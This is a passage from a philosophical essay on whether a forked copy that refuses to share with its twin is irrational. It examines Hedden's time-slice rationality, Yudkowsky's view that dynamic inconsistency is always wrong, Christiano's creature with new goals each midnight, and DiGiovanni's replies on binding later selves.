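Hedden thinks tragic sequences don't show that anyone is irrational. Philosophers have used them to condemn some preferences, such as the circular preferences about ice cream. But they have been reluctant to condemn a person who changes his mind about politics, although the losses have the same structure. Hedden compares such a loss to a symptom that many diseases can cause and that sometimes appears in a healthy person.

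Hedden argues that rationality governs only an agent's choice among its present options, which are the decisions it can make now. A series of acts isn't one of these options, because carrying it out requires later selves to cooperate. The original can decide whether to pay for its move, and A can decide whether to pay for its own, but nobody decides on both. Each decision may be rational, and if so, nobody has acted irrationally.

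Hedden allows for one kind of mistake. Suppose the young nobleman knew that he would carry out whatever he decided now. Then he should have decided both to sign the contract and to give nothing later. If he only signed, and left the later donation for his older self to decide, he was irrational. Similarly, an original that could cheaply bind A, but bought a split that A could cancel, would have chosen badly. The fault would lie in that purchase, not in the conflict between its preferences and A's.

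In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends the more general view that what someone ought to think at a time never depends directly on what they thought at other times, and that their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's. Doody, in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, explains that such a view rules out fundamentally diachronic requirements, which someone can violate without violating any requirement that applies at a single time. The original and A each have preferences that fit together at their own time, so if there are no fundamentally diachronic requirements, their conflict is not irrational.

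One of Hedden's main arguments for the view is about splitting. He argues that when a machine replaces a woman with two duplicates, we can know what each duplicate ought to believe without settling whether either of them is her, because what each ought to believe depends only on the evidence it now has. If so, the rules for belief can't mention personal identity.

That article deals only with belief. According to Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, the book in which Hedden later developed the view applies it to all requirements of rationality. But extending it to wants raises a difficulty. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Hedden considers Frank irrational because a given body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so Frank must be getting something wrong most of the time. Wants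 have no obvious counterpart to evidence. If reason allows many sets of wants, a time-slice view gives no grounds for criticizing a man who swaps one permissible set for another every hour.

The view therefore excuses A, but it also excuses the present-biased agent. Someone who finds him irrational could still criticise his preferences at a single moment, perhaps by arguing that tomorrow's rewards give him as much reason to act as today's. One could similarly argue that B's pleasure gives A as much reason to act as A's own pleasure does. That argument would count against A even if the original had been just as selfish towards B, so it would have nothing to do with inconsistency.

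### Always wrong, with an exemption

Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2008 comment, he wrote that in his decision theory dynamic inconsistency is "Always Wrong", and that it always implies that the agent is unstable under reflection. The economist Robin Hanson had mentioned people who want to commit to punishing anyone who hurts them but, once hurt, would rather not make the effort. Yudkowsky replied that an agent able to modify itself would stop wanting to avoid the effort.

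In another comment, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine the whole of time laid out like a crystal. Suppose we say that one decision is rational at one place in the crystal and a different decision is rational at another, even though the information and the utility function are the same at both. He compared this to saying that 2 + 2 makes 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis.

He limited the comparison to agents that have learned nothing relevant in between and are not selfish in a way that refers to "now", because that kind of selfishness changes the agent's utility function from one place to the other. The same reasoning exempts an agent whose selfishness refers to "I". The original's utility function counts both copies and A's counts only A, so A is solving a different problem from the original's.

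Even with this exemption, a selfish agent is unstable under reflection, because the original would change its values before the fork if it could. But Yudkowsky said that inconsistency always implies instability, while the argument from binding relies on the converse, that instability always implies inconsistency. A selfish agent that qualifies for the exemption is a counterexample to the converse, because it is unstable but not inconsistent.

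A drawback of the exemption is that it also covers the present-biased agent, whose selfishness refers to "now". Fewer agents are therefore at fault under Yudkowsky's comparison than under Strotz's account. Anyone who claims that the fork is dynamically inconsistent in Strotz's sense, and always wrong for that reason, needs an argument other than the one about Dallas and Minneapolis.

Yudkowsky also wrote that an AI following causal decision theory, if it could rewrite itself, would change how it responded to predictions other agents made after it was switched on, but not how it responded to earlier ones. He concluded that rewriting doesn't fix the reversal of preferences and only makes one temporal self win out over the others. An original that binds A also wins because it acts first. If A could have set the original's plans retroactively, it would have made the original plan to give A everything.

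One could direct the criticism at a theory of rationality instead of an agent. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states part of dynamic consistency as the condition that rationality should allow you to carry out a series of acts if it is the best strategy for reaching your goals. Selfishness seems to fail this condition because a selfish A can't rationally carry out the original's plan to share, but the condition is about "your" goals, and sharing no longer serves A's goals by the time A chooses.

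Kosoy, who compared forking to discounting, argues that it is always sensible to precommit to caring about one's copies, and that people who don't are to that extent irrational. This is plausible for an original that could commit itself but doesn't, which is the kind of mistake Hedden recognises in the young nobleman. It is less clear that it applies to A. The commitment was sensible for the original because both copies were its future. If A follows the same advice when it wakes up, it will commit to caring about any copies it later splits into, which won't include B.

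### A creature with new goals every midnight

Christiano's 2022 essay gives an example in which wanting to bind one's successor seems to show no fault in anyone. He imagines a creature whose goals change completely each midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday perhaps something else. Each day it pursues that day's goals rationally. The Monday creature would like to stop the change because it knows the work on art will end at midnight, but the Tuesday creature has no special reason to resume Monday's projects.

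Someone could object that the creature is at odds with itself and would be better off if it weren't. Christiano answers that an unstable agent wants to change itself by definition, and that this gives it no further reason to help its predecessor or successor. He thinks that calling the creature one agent or a series of agents, one for each day, is a matter of wording. The daily agents might do well to cooperate, but whether they should doesn't depend on their being made of the same cells.

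Christiano mentions two ways cooperation might still arise. Tuesday might think its choice is linked to Monday's, so that if it is kind to Wednesday, Monday will have been kind to it. Or Monday might have prepared something useful for Tuesday because it predicted Tuesday would repay the favour. In reply to a commenter, Christiano agreed that this would work only for agents that don't let what they have already learned settle their choice, or that are unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. An ordinary Tuesday creature that has already received Monday's help gains nothing by repaying it. Copy A is in the same position with everything the original saved for the two copies.

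A looks worse than the comparison suggests, because A still wants "the most for me" and can understand the original's plan from the inside, while the creature has entirely new goals on Tuesday. But A also shares more with the original than the creature on Tuesday shares with its Monday self, since A and the original both want A to do well. If the creature isn't irrational for abandoning everything it cared about on Monday, it is hard to see why A would be irrational for abandoning half of what the original cared about.

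### Why an earlier preference should bind anyone

In the 2009 comments on *The Lifespan Dilemma*, the commenter who doubted that he should care about his copies asked why his wish for them to cooperate should bind them, when they would presumably know more than he did. He said he would hate to be bound by what he thought about "cooties" at nine.

The reply was that this knowledge is irrelevant, because it isn't what changes the copies' preferences. People evolved in a world without copying, where it worked well enough to care about the experiences one expects to have. On this account, the change after a fork is a quirk of how humans make decisions.

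The reply is right that A has no special authority. A nine-year-old who avoids girls because of cooties later learns that he was mistaken. A has learned only that it is A, which the original's plan already allowed for.

However, the appeal to evolution doesn't give the original's preference any authority either. The original cares about both copies because it anticipates both streams of experience, while A cares only about itself because it anticipates only its own. If A's indifference to B is a quirk, the original's concern for B comes from the same quirk, so we would need some other reason to trust the earlier preference.

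The doubter also objected to the word "self-modification", because he thought it implied that a decision made now would hold. He preferred to speak of deciding, which everyone has experienced. A person who decides to go on a diet is trying to bind his future selves, and everybody knows how weakly such decisions bind. The doubter's opponent answered that minds able to make their decisions stick would have an advantage, because their copies would cooperate better. This is probably true, but it concerns success rather than consistency. The neighbours would also save money if they could bind each other to leave the fence alone, and we don't call them inconsistent for being unable to do so.

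### What an unbound copy can say

Suppose the original wanted to bind A but couldn't. A can now say that nobody made a binding commitment, and that keeping everything is rational given what it wants. A commenter on LessWrong suggested this reply in a discussion of a different puzzle, in which a predictor puts a bomb in the left-hand box only if it expects a person to take the right-hand one. Taking the right-hand box costs money, so before looking, even a selfish person would want to commit to the left-hand one. If he hasn't committed and then sees the bomb, he can say that he never did and that avoiding being burned is now rational.

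DiGiovanni defends the same kind of reply with Hedden's view, on which "you" at one time and "you" at a later time are different decision-makers. If the earlier one can bind the later one, it should. But intending that the later one will do something neither binds it nor obliges it to follow through, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. If things turn out badly from the earlier self's point of view, DiGiovanni blames that self's inability to bind the later one.

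A natural objection is that rational people follow through on their intentions, and there is always some delay between forming an intention and acting on it. DiGiovanni answers that in most ordinary cases nothing relevant changes during the delay, or the intention leaves nothing to decide. He also thinks that everyday resolutions succeed because they change what the later self wants. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise than to turn back, and someone who has promised to keep a secret may feel bad about telling it. Copy A inherited the original's intention to share. If it also inherited a conscience that made taking the units unpleasant, it might share, but it would then be acting on its own present wants.

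A question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this position look wasteful. In the Parfit's hitchhiker case, a man stranded in a desert will get a lift only if the driver predicts that he will pay once they reach the city. In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay. Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. One could likewise ask A why the original should have to give up nearly 50 units for a lock when A could simply share.

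DiGiovanni replies by replacing the later self with the hitchhiker's mother. She values his survival as much as he does, and she finds him already safe in the city with a frail and harmless driver, who demands that she burn $5. Her son is safe whatever she does, so nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn the money. By the time A chooses, the original has likewise either paid for a lock or not, and A can't refund the price by sharing. Sharing would give B 50 units, whereas burning the money would achieve nothing, but A doesn't care what B receives.

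A's reply depends on separability, which requires an agent to treat each choice as a new problem. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson relies on this condition in a forum comment about agents who can't rank some pairs of options. Such an agent may reach a point where it can take something worse than an option it had earlier. Gustafsson says the earlier option should not concern the agent now, because it is no longer available. Yet he uses this claim in arguing that the agent's preferences are irrational, since an agent with better preferences would not have reached that point.

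Hedden and Gustafsson can therefore agree that an agent should ignore what it could have done earlier, but still disagree about whether its preferences are at fault. A's reply also leaves open whether A's preferences are at fault. It shows that taking everything is rational for a copy that cares only about itself, but a critic can still claim that a rational copy would care about more than itself. The commenter who wrote the reply for the person facing the bomb wasn't sure how to answer that reply, unless someone could show that such selfish values were wrong.
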